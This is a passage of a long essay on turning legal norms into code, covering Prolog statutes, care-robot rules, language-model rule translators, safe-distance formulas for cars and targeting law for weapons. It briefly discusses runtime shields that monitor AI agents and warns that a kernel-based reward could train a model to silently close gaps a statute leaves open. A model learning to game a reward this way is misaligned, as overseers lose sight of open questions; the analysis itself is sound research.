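The same subsection raises another problem. Suppose a foundling is a citizen because the parents are unknown, and someone later identifies them and establishes that neither qualified. The program then withdraws the child's citizenship, because it drops a conclusion reached for lack of contrary information once that information arrives. Sergot and colleagues remark that the drafters don't seem to have anticipated this and that the Act has no provision for it. A court might decide that the child was never a citizen, that citizenship ends on the day of the discovery, or that a person who has lived for years as a citizen stays one. The text leaves the question open, so rereading it won't show that the program is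 wrong. The program settles the question anyway, and a user who sees only the output can't tell that it was open.

A programmer can correct a predicate that misstates the norm as soon as someone reports the error. If a predicate silently settles a question the norm leaves open, fixing it requires either someone with the authority to answer the question or a program that can flag it as open.

### Leith's objection

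Philip Leith, a computer scientist who had moved to the law school at Queen's University Belfast, attacked this kind of programming in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986). Leith (2010) writes in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* that the dispute became so heated that the journal which had published the paper distanced itself from it. His main complaint is that legislation has to be interpreted in a social setting, and that the programmers had removed that setting and presented what was left as the law. They assumed, as Hart did, that most law has an agreed core which one can extract and formalize, but Leith denies that such a core exists.

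Leith and a colleague, John Morison, gathered most of the evidence by interviewing barristers. One barrister, who practised licensing law, said that authorities had defined every word of the statute and that the breweries would pay for argument over the tiniest point. Leith asks the reader to imagine two litigants in court, each holding a printout with their own name as the winner.

Sergot and colleagues had disclaimed any attempt to simulate legal reasoning, and wanted to apply rules mechanically to individual cases. They reported finding less imprecision than they expected, and said they could usually identify the intended meaning easily where the text was imprecise or ambiguous. But identifying the intended meaning is interpretation, so their report supports a good part of Leith's point. A court might have read the text differently, even where the six computer scientists found its meaning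 easy to identify.

The claim that law has no core is harder to accept on this evidence, because barristers see the disputes that somebody is willing to pay for. Nobody hires a barrister to find out whether a child born in Leeds to two British citizens is British, and the program's rules answer that question correctly. The objection is still right that coding a statute always involves interpreting it, even where the interpretation is so easy that the coder doesn't notice, and this narrower point is more useful.

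Leith is also right that code stays fixed while courts keep reinterpreting the law. The translators of 1983 had no judgments to take into account, but every later judgment on the Act could be a reason to revise the program. Researchers with much longer experience of encoded norms complain of the same burden. In De Vos, Fornara and colleagues' *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, the record of a 2025 seminar, Julian Padget and Harko Verhagen write that they long believed norms were the way to capture human requirements, and have concluded that norms, though precise, are "brittle, hard to write and hard(er) to maintain".

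One way to reduce the risk is to write code that lawyers can check. *LE for LA* presents section 1(1) of the same Act in Logical English, a notation that resembles ordinary English and runs on a version of Prolog. A lawyer who cannot read Prolog has a fair chance of spotting a misstatement in the Logical English version. It is still hard to notice where that version settles an open question, because the sentence that settles it looks just like the sentences around it.

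### One rule for a care robot

For autonomous machines, the most developed method of translation is SLEEC, which stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, demonstrate it on a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Engineers first list what the robot can perceive and do. Lawyers, ethicists, users and others then choose the principles that matter and find a proxy for each, meaning something concrete that can stand in for the principle. For autonomy they chose assent, which the robot can detect through speech recognition. From the proxy they derived a rule about falls, which in plain words runs as follows:

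*When* a person is on the floor, *then* call emergency support within 4 minutes, *unless* the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

The rule has a trigger, a deadline and an exception with its own consequence. Each part corresponds to an event the robot can detect, a quantity it can read or an action it can take, so the rule already consists of predicates.

Calinescu and colleagues show how automatic tools find faults in such rules. Another rule requires the robot to call emergency support within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the alarm goes off a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by minute 3, but the fall rule forbids one until minute 4. A tool that compares rules in pairs detects this conflict. One fix is to shorten the ban on calling to 1 minute.

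A different tool, which examines all the rules together, found a worse fault. An unconscious person can't assent, so "does not assent" is true of them and the robot must not call for help. The repair adds a predicate, so that the ban applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot must then be able to check whether someone is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and waiting for a reply. The tool could find the fault only because the requirements included getting help to an unresponsive person. Without that requirement, the original rule is consistent.

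Treating silence as refusal clearly misstated what the group meant by autonomy. The 1-minute ban was given that length to avoid a clash with the smoke alarm rule, but it also determines how long the robot must respect the refusal of a conscious person who has fallen. After that minute, the revised rules neither require nor forbid a call. How far a carer should defer to someone with a mild cognitive impairment who refuses help is a difficult ethical and legal question, and the length of the ban partly settles it, even though it was chosen for another reason.

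### Rules that pass every test

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) connects SLEEC rules to a running robot. Its enforcer reads the robot's sensors, determines which rules apply, and overrides the robot's planned tasks when a rule requires something else, so it is effectively a runtime shield. The setting is a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes, and one of the nine rules covers mealtimes. If a patient isn't ready, the robot reminds them to eat. If the patient is asleep, the robot wakes them gently within 5 minutes or, failing that, alerts a nurse. If the patient is in REM sleep, the robot lets them sleep and informs the nurse. Under the last clause, it alerts the nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar).

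How do these "unless" clauses fit together? De Sanctis and colleagues treat them as nested, so that a later clause takes effect only if the conditions of all the earlier ones hold. A patient who is at risk of hypoglycaemia and asleep, but not in REM sleep, therefore gets a gentle awakening, and the robot alerts a nurse only if that fails. Many readers of the English rule would expect it to alert the nurse at once. Either reading is possible, and the choice between them matters to the patient. (Formal systems for handling exceptions make such choices explicit, and come up later.)

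The researchers ran 750 tests with randomly assigned conditions, and the enforcer produced the expected response every time, with an average delay of about 76 milliseconds. This is strong evidence that the software follows the rules. But the researchers derived the expected responses from the same nested reading, so the tests could not show whether a nurse would read the rule differently. De Vos and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether a system's design respects its policies, from validation, which checks whether the policies represent what people need. The 750 tests were a form of verification. For validation, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academic experts who worked in fields related to computer science and had published on SLEEC. The experts improved the rules but disagreed about whether the rule against sharing a patient's data without consent protected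 the patient's autonomy or merely reflected a legal requirement.

One line of the published code contains small examples of both errors. It defines a room as "too warm" if the temperature is at least 26 °C, but the programmer's comment beside it reads "Above 26 Celsius". The code and the comment conflict at exactly 26 °C, so one of them is misstated, which is easy to fix. The choice of 26 also determines what "too warm" means for a diabetic patient about to exercise, and no test of the software can show whether that choice is right. Traffic law offers a much richer example of the problems with replacing a word with a number.

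### The same text, different code

Programmers can turn the same rule into very different programs, which suggests that interpretation is harder than the Imperial College group found it. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Shay, Hartzog and colleagues (2013) tested this with speed limits, which look as definite as any rule. They recorded a car's speed during a commute of about an hour and gave the data and the speed limits to 52 programmers. Working separately, each had to write a program that would count the violations and issue tickets. The results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

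A hypothetical example helps explain such a range. Suppose the speed limit is 100 km/h and a sensor records a car's speed every second. The car travels at 103 km/h for 40 seconds, drops to 99 for one second, and returns to 103 for another 20. A program that counts each reading above the limit issues 60 tickets. One that counts unbroken periods of speeding issues two, and one that counts journeys with any speeding issues one. A program that allows a tolerance of 5 km/h, as police officers often do, issues none. The four programmers agree on what "100 km/h" means, but differ on what counts as one offence and whether to enforce the limit to the letter, because the speed limit alone doesn't settle either point.

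Some of the programmers received a detailed specification that lawyers had reviewed. Their results still varied, but less than the others'. So a good part of the disagreement came from questions that a specification could have answered in advance, though even this careful one missed some.

Legal training, which the programmers lacked, evidently doesn't eliminate the spread. In *Converting Copyright Legislation into Machine-Executable Code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021), legally trained coders spent two weeks independently translating provisions of Australian copyright law. Their encodings became significantly more alike when they first agreed on the key legal terms to use as predicates, but they still made different interpretive choices. A shared vocabulary can also make a poor encoding look better than it is. Coders who agree to treat "copy" and "substantial part" as single predicates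 will write similar rules even if that is a poor way to divide up the statute.

### Agreeing that a word is open

Lawyers might at least be able to mark the words that need attention before anyone starts coding. Researchers tested this with 20 law students at Maastricht University, who worked in ten pairs. Each student read roughly 5,000 words from four European legal texts, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the European Convention on Human Rights, and listed the words they considered open-textured. The researchers used the term broadly, to include ambiguity, vagueness and contested values such as justice as well as Waismann's kind of openness. In a second round, each student saw their partner's list and tried to resolve the differences.

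The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck. If *p*ₒ is the share of words on which they agree and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average rose from 0.24 in the first round to 0.70 in the second. If two students each marked 100 words in a text of 1,000, chance alone would make them agree on 82% of the words, mostly ones that neither marked. A kappa of 0.24 would then mean that they had marked about 32 of the same words, and a kappa of 0.70 would mean about 73.

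The higher figure comes from students who had just read each other's answers, so it shows that they could be persuaded rather than that they had independently reached the same judgment. When they worked alone in the first round, they listed 761 different words, and partners agreed on only 106 of them. If only the agreed words are counted, 48% of the clauses in the GDPR contain something open-textured, compared with 74.8% if all the words are counted.

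The students also rated how open each word was on a scale from 1 to 5. When both members of a pair had marked a word, their ratings differed by an average of 1.1 points in the first round and 1.26 in the second. The researchers considered this difference small, but ratings chosen uniformly at random would differ by 1.6 points on average, so the students seem to have agreed only loosely on how open the words were.

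Four careful readers can produce a usable list of open-textured clauses, which helps projects with small budgets. Before the main experiment, two law students and two of the researchers compiled their own list from the same texts. They marked 59.9% of all clauses as open-textured, against 65.9% in the final list from the 20 students, and the two lists largely contained the same clauses, with a kappa of about 0.75.

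However, the annotators in the experiment only marked words and did not have to apply them to cases. Two lawyers can agree that "appropriate" is open in a duty to take appropriate security measures and still disagree about whether a hospital that stores patient records without encryption has complied. A designer can learn from the high kappa where to expect disagreement, but not how it will be resolved. Unmarked words can also be disputed. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court had to decide whether a driver who unbuckled a seat belt while waiting at a red light had done so "while driving", and held that the driver had, though few annotators would have marked "driving" before that case arose.

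### Language models as translators

Translating rules by hand is slow, and a general-purpose agent may be subject to hundreds of pages of them, so developers have begun to use language models to do it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small language for writing rules that a program enforces while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, predicates to check, and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. For the company's payment agent, the trigger would be a proposed transfer, the predicates would be "exceeds €5,000" and "no manager's signature", and the response would be to ask a manager.

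Developers can write such rules by hand, but Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. In tests with simulated robots, about 96% of the actions that the model's rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazardous actions. For self-driving cars, the model's rules prevented breaches of traffic law in five of eight scenarios. Newer models would probably do better. Such scores depend on someone having already labelled each action as hazardous or safe, so they can measure how often rules misstate a norm, but not how often they silently settle a question the norm left open.

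*ShieldAgent*, by Chen, Kang and Li (2025), starts a step earlier, with the policy documents themselves. A language model extracts rules that a program can check and links them to the kinds of action they govern. When an agent proposes an action, the system retrieves the relevant rules, checks them using software tools, and combines the results into a probabilistic judgement of whether the action is safe. It identified about 90% of the violations in the paper's tests. The model does the work that the Imperial College group did by trial and error, on documents that no one may ever have considered turning into code.

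It is therefore important that people can inspect what the model has produced. The computer scientist Ken Satoh has built agents that check their plans against legal rules in a logic program. Lawyers and many developers find such programs hard to understand, so Satoh suggests, in a proposal recorded by De Vos and colleagues, that developers write the rules in ordinary language, that a language model translate them into logic, and that the system translate its conclusions back. Everyone could then use the system without learning logic. But a lawyer who reads only the English rules and the English conclusions never sees the code that connects them. If the model has turned "does not assent" into "refuses", a fluent explanation of the outcome may well hide the change.

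Another option is to put a more structured language between the text and the program, and have a machine check what it can. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose that a language model translate statutes into a formal language that extends Catala, an existing programming language for law. A small, separate program called the kernel then accepts or rejects the translation. It checks that every operation applies to the right kind of object, and it uses a logical solver to look for inputs that would violate stated constraints, such as the rule that a tax bill cannot be negative. Pairing a language model with a checker in this way has worked very well in mathematics.

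This approach is very promising for some laws. Under the German Civil Code, a one-month period triggered by an event on 31 January ends on the last day of February, since February has no 31st. If that day is a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday, the deadline moves to the next working day. If a letter arrived on 31 January 2026, for example, the period would have ended on Saturday 28 February, so the deadline was Monday 2 March. A program can apply these rules to every date without error, which is useful because missed deadlines are among the most common reasons people sue lawyers.

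Heydari and Leowald promise less for open-textured law. Their example is the five-factor American test of whether Congress may regulate an activity because it substantially affects interstate commerce. The kernel can check that the analysis addresses all five factors in the right order and gives a written justification for each. But the language model supplies the premise about whether growing a plant at home is "economic in nature". An argument can therefore pass every check while resting on a premise no judge would accept, though a reader can see where the premise entered.

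The proposal's most original part is its training method. Language models improved quickly at mathematics once proof checkers could automatically reward correct proofs, and Heydari and Leowald want to use the kernel in the same way for law. A translation earns the full reward if it is well formed and passes a set of tests that lawyers have drawn from commentaries and worked examples, a partial reward if it is well formed but fails the tests, and no reward otherwise. They had not yet compared the system with others. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala and 88.8% of the results had valid syntax, but a program with valid syntax may still misstate the tax rules.

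Heydari and Leowald call the kernel's reward perfect but concede that the kernel cannot guarantee that a translation encodes the right rule. Tests will catch many misstatements, since a wrong rule will eventually give a wrong answer to a worked example. But they may miss a translation that silently settles a question the statute leaves open. The kernel checks, among other things, that every input produces a defined output. Suppose the model translates the foundling rule twice. If someone identifies the parents years later, one version reports a gap and the other withdraws the child's citizenship. The first version fails the check and the second passes, and if no commentary discusses the case, no test will count against the second. A model trained on many such rewards could learn to close every gap it finds in a statute.

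The design does not make this inevitable. Catala already returns special results when no rule applies or two exceptions conflict, and Heydari and Leowald want to send the model's most uncertain failures to legal experts. The set of tests could also include cases on which commentators disagree, and give full marks only for the answer "unsettled". Someone would have to collect those cases, and the Maastricht results suggest that four careful readers could find most of the clauses worth searching.

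## Replacing a standard with a measurement: safe distance in traffic law

The duty to keep a safe distance from the car in front is probably the legal standard that loses the least when turned into a predicate. Under § 4(1) of Germany's road traffic regulations, as *SanDRA* (2025) translates it, drivers must generally leave enough room to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The provision doesn't specify a distance in metres or how sudden the braking might be. But a car can measure speeds and gaps, and physics relates them to stopping distances.

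### The formula

The best-known replacement comes from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They present it as one interpretation of the duty of care, which in tort law requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident, given reasonable assumptions about the worst that other drivers will do. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car with traffic on all sides can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it.

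When one car follows another, the worst case is that the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car needs a moment to respond and then brakes too. The minimum safe distance is

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *w*² / (2*c*),

or zero if the result is negative, where

- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* the speed of the front car;
- ρ is the rear car's response time;
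- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- *b* is the least it will brake afterwards;
- *c* is the most the front car might brake.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 3 m/s² and *c* is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s before it starts to brake. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, it stops in 38.5 metres and the safe distance falls to 23.9 metres.

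When the gap is shorter than *d*, the situation is dangerous and the rear car must respond properly. It may accelerate by at most *a* during the response time, and must then brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this will never hit the car ahead, provided that the front car never brakes harder than *c* or drives backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that no collisions occur. A shield can enforce this requirement directly, as the shield for the hot-water tank enforced its 93-litre limit.

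### Whoever sets the parameters decides

The value *b* is the least braking, in m/s², that the designer commits the car to. A car that follows 30 metres behind another at 20 m/s is too close if *b* is 4 and far enough away if *b* is 6, though the German provision is the same in both cases. An engineer cannot find the right value just by testing the brakes, because a car that can brake at 8 m/s² could have any lower *b*. The choice depends partly on how sharply passengers should have to stop and how much road each car should occupy.

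Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss the same trade-off for *c*. A high value covers more of what the front car might do but makes the rear car more defensive. At the extreme, the rear car treats every car ahead as stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible. The table shows what several choices would mean for a lane of five-metre cars that all travel at 20 m/s and keep exactly the minimum gap. For comparison, it includes the Dutch guideline of a two-second gap, which *CARE Drive* (2026) uses to place an automated car behind a cyclist.

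| Assumption | Gap | Cars per hour, to the nearest hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 23.9 m | 2,500 |
| Two-second guideline | 40.0 m | 1,600 |
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more | 43.2 m | 1,500 |
| Same, but the front car could stop instantly | 68.2 m | 1,000 |

The word "safe" doesn't determine how much traffic a society should give up for a larger margin. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the parameters, with different values for human drivers and robots, and for wet or icy roads. This seems right, since the regulator would openly make a choice that a manufacturer would otherwise make in its software. Researchers don't agree on one set of values. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a similar formula with a response time of 0.75 seconds and different braking values,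 which gives about 38 metres at the same speeds.

A parameter can also be wrong. Suppose the designer assumes that the car will brake at 6 m/s², but worn tyres allow only 4. If the car follows at 23.9 metres and everything else happens as in the worst case, it hits the stationary front car at about 45 km/h, even though the proof contains no mistake. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites earlier work showing that braking ability and road friction vary so much that fixed parameters are either unsafe or too conservative. It proposes using a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, to adapt the safety margins to the surroundings. The margins may then fit the road better, but their safety depends on how accurately the model assesses the conditions.

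### Why the replacement works

Despite these difficulties, the formula is a good substitute for the standard. It needs only speeds, distances and a few physical limits, and the same mechanics govern every car. Cars follow one another constantly and in much the same way, which favours a rule over a standard. People who disagree about *b* can calculate the difference it makes in metres.

Traffic law also suits formalization better than most law. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), Henry Prakken examined the Dutch rules from the viewpoint of research on AI and law. He found them mostly precise, because drivers can coordinate safely only if they know what to expect from each other. There are fairly few rules, they seldom change, and they hardly ever refer to a driver's state of mind.

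Prakken also suggests that a designer doesn't have to capture the full legal meaning of a vague term, and needs only a policy that complies with it. If every court would accept 45 metres as a safe distance at 72 km/h, a car that always keeps 45 metres at that speed complies, even if nobody knows whether 30 would be enough. The suggestion applies well beyond traffic.

This works only where caution is lawful and has little downside. A car that drops back another ten metres at 72 km/h loses half a second. But Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids impeding traffic as well as endangering it, and Prakken describes how excessive caution can break a rule of this kind. Google had limited its cars to 25 mph on roads with a 35 mph limit, for safety. Police in California stopped one that was doing 24 mph with a long queue behind it. The state forbids driving so slowly that it blocks the "normal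 and reasonable movement of traffic", a phrase that is no easier to define than "safe".

### What a driver has to know besides the distance

The formula covers only one of a driver's many duties. Dutch drivers must keep as far to the right as possible, except in a motorway traffic jam. They must not block a junction, unless a police officer orders them to stop there. The regulations themselves settle many such conflicts. Temporary signs override permanent ones, and an officer's instructions override both signs and rules. Prakken thinks existing logics for defeasible rules (rules that hold unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides them) can represent this structure well.

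Prakken is much less optimistic about exceptions that nobody has listed. Article 5 prohibits dangerous conduct that no specific rule covers, and overrides the specific rules whenever obeying them would cause danger or impede traffic. As with Fuller's memorial truck, a program can't recognize that a new situation calls for an exception nobody has encoded. Prakken considers whether a car could learn from decided cases instead, but concludes that Dutch decisions on traffic liability are too few and too inconsistent for it to learn reliably what to do.

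Those decisions also rely on a good deal of common sense. The owner of a motor vehicle that hits a cyclist or pedestrian is almost always liable, so a careful driver has to anticipate other people's mistakes. One Dutch court remarked that it isn't unusual for cyclists in a large city like Amsterdam to ride in the dark without lights. A driver near a bus stop or a pedestrian crossing should expect people to step into the road. One of RSS's five informal rules, to be careful where visibility is limited, covers some of this, but someone has to specify what counts as careful in each kind of place.

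Some conduct is illegal but still acceptable to most people. Prakken mentions drivers who illegally cross a lane marking to get past a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming the other way. A shield that treats the marking as absolute leaves the car stuck behind the obstacle. A designer who permits the manoeuvre has decided when a machine may break the law, and most manufacturers would not want to put that decision in writing.

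### Consequences that nobody wanted

Even the rules that RSS does contain can have surprising implications. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) translated several of the informal rules into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. They used the philosopher John Horty's version, which represents a situation as a tree of possible futures and gives each future a value. Choosing an action rules out some futures. An action is optimal unless some alternative would do better no matter what the other drivers did, and a car ought to bring about a result if every optimal action guarantees it.

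One of the RSS rules is that right of way is given, not taken. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first wrote this as a duty to ensure the following:

*the car does not proceed, or everyone else has given way to it.*

Suppose the car skids on a wet road and can't help entering the junction. It can no longer satisfy the condition by staying out, so the logic derives a duty to satisfy it by making everybody else give way. This is absurd, since the car has no control over the other drivers. The repaired version gives all the drivers a collective duty to let somebody go, and forbids each car to proceed until it has received the right of way.

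The absurd duty came from one translation of an English slogan, not from the equations of RSS, so it is better evidence about the risks of encoding than about RSS. Another of their results concerns the design of RSS itself. An RSS car considers every other car separately, calculates how much it must brake for each, and obeys the strictest requirement. This keeps the calculation fast and makes the proof possible, but it also makes the car ignore collisions between other cars, even ones it helps cause. If it brakes repeatedly for no good reason, the driver behind may have to brake too, and a third car may hit the second. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that RSS in effect allows a car to facilitate such accidents.

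A car could satisfy RSS in full and still break Dutch law, because Article 5 forbids conduct that may cause danger on the road, whoever the danger affects. The third driver was following too closely, and nobody would collide if everyone obeyed the rules, but automated cars share the road with people who don't obey them.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out RSS's rule about limited visibility and its duty to avoid an accident if one can do so without causing another, because they considered both too vague to formalize. The Mobileye paper does give equations for avoiding accidents, so the vagueness is partly in the rule's short wording. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's later paper *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) identifies a more lasting difficulty. RSS is meant to permit assertive driving and forbid aggressive driving, but the boundary between them depends on what a particular society accepts.

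### Newer rules and a closed freeway

Researchers have since formalized much more of traffic law, mostly in temporal logic, which can express conditions over time, such as a duty to stop before the junction if the light is red. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) notes that these logics can measure by what margin a car complies, as well as whether it does. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) uses such measures so that vehicles can pursue their own objectives once they meet the legal requirements, instead of always seeking the widest possible margin. *SanDRA* comes close to putting a shield around a language model. The model suggests driving manoeuvres, and a separate program checks them against formal rules, including the one on safe distance.

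Writing the rules as code remains difficult. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate twenty traffic rules into Prolog, keeping the rules' original open-textured wording. The best method, which made the model describe the road scene before writing code, got 15 of the 20 right. A newer model might well do better. All twenty rules come from German court decisions about a single road marking, the solid white line. Courts have had to explain repeatedly what this line forbids, even though it looks like one of the more definite things in traffic law.

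Many automated cars also break rules that are clear. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to derive requirements from Chinese traffic law and built a runtime monitor to check them. They tested it on 20 automated driving systems in a competition held on real roads with simulated traffic. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians, and 17 made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings. The organizers had designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving. The monitor could still be useful, because experts confirmed its findings. Jian and colleagues leave for future work the situations in which a car may have good reason to break a rule.

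Unusual road situations still cause trouble for the most experienced operators. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the robotaxi company Waymo off the state's freeways. Three of its cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280. Officers were holding back traffic at the time, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

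Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It suspended freeway driving in May and recalled about 4,000 vehicles after 13 incidents at closed construction zones; in some, cars drove past ramp-closure signs (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). Freeway rides had resumed by late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

The November incidents involve the kind of situation that worried Prakken, though ABC News gives no technical cause for them and they are not evidence that formal rules failed. "Do not enter a closed road" and "do not pass police who are holding back traffic" are easy rules to write, but to follow them a car has to recognize that a row of cones closes the road, or that a patrol car weaving slowly across the lanes is giving an order. A car could disobey that order by overtaking the patrol car and still keep a safe distance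 from every vehicle around it. Before Waymo may return to California's freeways, it has to show that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them safely.

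## Distinction: deciding who and what may be attacked

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at lawful targets. Whether a target is lawful depends on what the person or object is, and often on what a person is doing and why. A weapon can't comply without making these judgments, whereas a car can keep a safe distance from a vehicle without knowing whether it is a bus, an ambulance or a tank. A runtime shield for a weapon would need a predicate, *lawfulTarget*, and would block an attack on any person or object for which it was false.

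### What the predicate must contain

Most of the conditions come from *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and is published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone outside the armed forces and a few similar categories of fighter. In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian. Under Article 51(3), civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

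Soldiers can gain protection too. Article 41, which Wood (2026) quotes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This includes people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or whom wounds or sickness have left unable to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. For a person *x* at time *t*, the predicate is therefore roughly

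*lawfulTarget*(*x*, *t*) = (*fighter*(*x*, *t*) or *directPart*(*x*, *t*)) and not *horsDeCombat*(*x*, *t*) and not *speciallyProtected*(*x*, *t*),

where the last condition covers army medics and chaplains, among others.

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Hospitals and some cultural property have further protection.

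Each of these predicates needs a time, as "is a parent of" did in the British Nationality Act. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of December 2025, gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only while the army uses it for that purpose.

To implement the rule on doubt, a programmer has to choose the default for each predicate separately. Prolog treats whatever it can't prove as false. That convention would have denied citizenship to foundlings, but it seems to help when the shield can't prove that someone is a fighter, because the shield then treats that person as a civilian. It is dangerous for a wounded soldier, because a shield that can't prove the soldier is *hors de combat* will treat the soldier as able to fight. The programmer also has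 to decide how much uncertainty amounts to doubt, since hardly any attack would be lawful if any uncertainty were enough.

The conditions also differ in how much a sensor could establish.

| Condition | What sensors might detect | What depends on intention or function | What lawyers dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter in an armed group | Weapons, clothing | The person's role in the group | Which roles count |
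| Direct part in hostilities | Firing a gun, laying a mine | Whether the act is meant to help one side | What "direct" means |
| Surrender | Raised hands, a white flag | The intention to surrender | Whether a white flag is enough |
| Incapacity | Wounds, lack of movement | Whether the person can still fight | Whether a defenceless soldier is in the enemy's "power" before capture |
| Military objective | Shape, radar signals, movement | Current use, the enemy's plans | Whether an attack begins when someone activates a weapon or when it selects an object |

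### Taking a direct part in hostilities

No treaty defines direct participation. Between 2003 and 2008 the ICRC held five meetings on the question, each with 40 to 50 legal experts. The result was guidance by one of its legal advisers, Melzer (2009), *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. It requires an act to meet three criteria, which Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* partly summarizes:

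- *Threshold of harm*: the act is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among protected people and property.
- *Direct causation*: the act causes that harm in one step, or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does.
- *Belligerent nexus*: the purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict at another's expense.

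A civilian who repairs a militia's software from home may well be doing an integral part of a drone attack if the repair keeps that attack going. If the repair only prepares the software for whatever the militia does next month, the causal link is probably too loose. Even an observer who could see every keystroke would need to know how the repair fitted into the militia's plans to tell these cases apart.

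The third criterion is even harder to judge from camera footage. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base, which could look the same on video whatever the thief's motive. A thief who means to sell the weapons for personal gain remains protected, but one who takes them to help the enemy is directly participating in hostilities and may be attacked for as long as the participation lasts.

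Weapons are a poor guide to who or what may be attacked. Under Article 13 of the Protocol, a civilian medical unit doesn't lose its protection because its staff carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. Wood points out that an unarmed person who acts as a lookout or directs mortar fire by mobile phone can be taking a direct part in hostilities.

Under the guidance, a person can also lose protection by taking on a continuous combat function in an organized armed group. That person forfeits civilian status and, according to *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017), may be attacked at any time until they effectively withdraw. A farmer who occasionally fights at night is a lawful target only during those acts, while a full-time member with a combat function is a lawful target even when asleep. To tell them apart, a shield would need a record of a person's conduct over weeks,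 and someone would have to decide how much fighting makes the function continuous.

Melzer states that the guidance isn't binding, expresses only the ICRC's views and doesn't necessarily reflect what most of the experts thought. An encoder who writes the three criteria into a shield therefore adopts one organization's reading of the treaty. That may be the best reading available, but the specification should record that someone chose it.

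### Surrender and wounds

Wood argues that recognizing surrender doesn't require the ability to read intentions. Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that machines can't recognize surrender because they lack this ability, but Article 41 protects a soldier who *clearly expresses* an intention to surrender, so the soldier has to make the intention visible. Soldiers can lay down their arms and raise their hands, aircraft can waggle their wings, and ships can lower their flags. Machines can recognize these signals, and Wood reports that some existing platforms already do.

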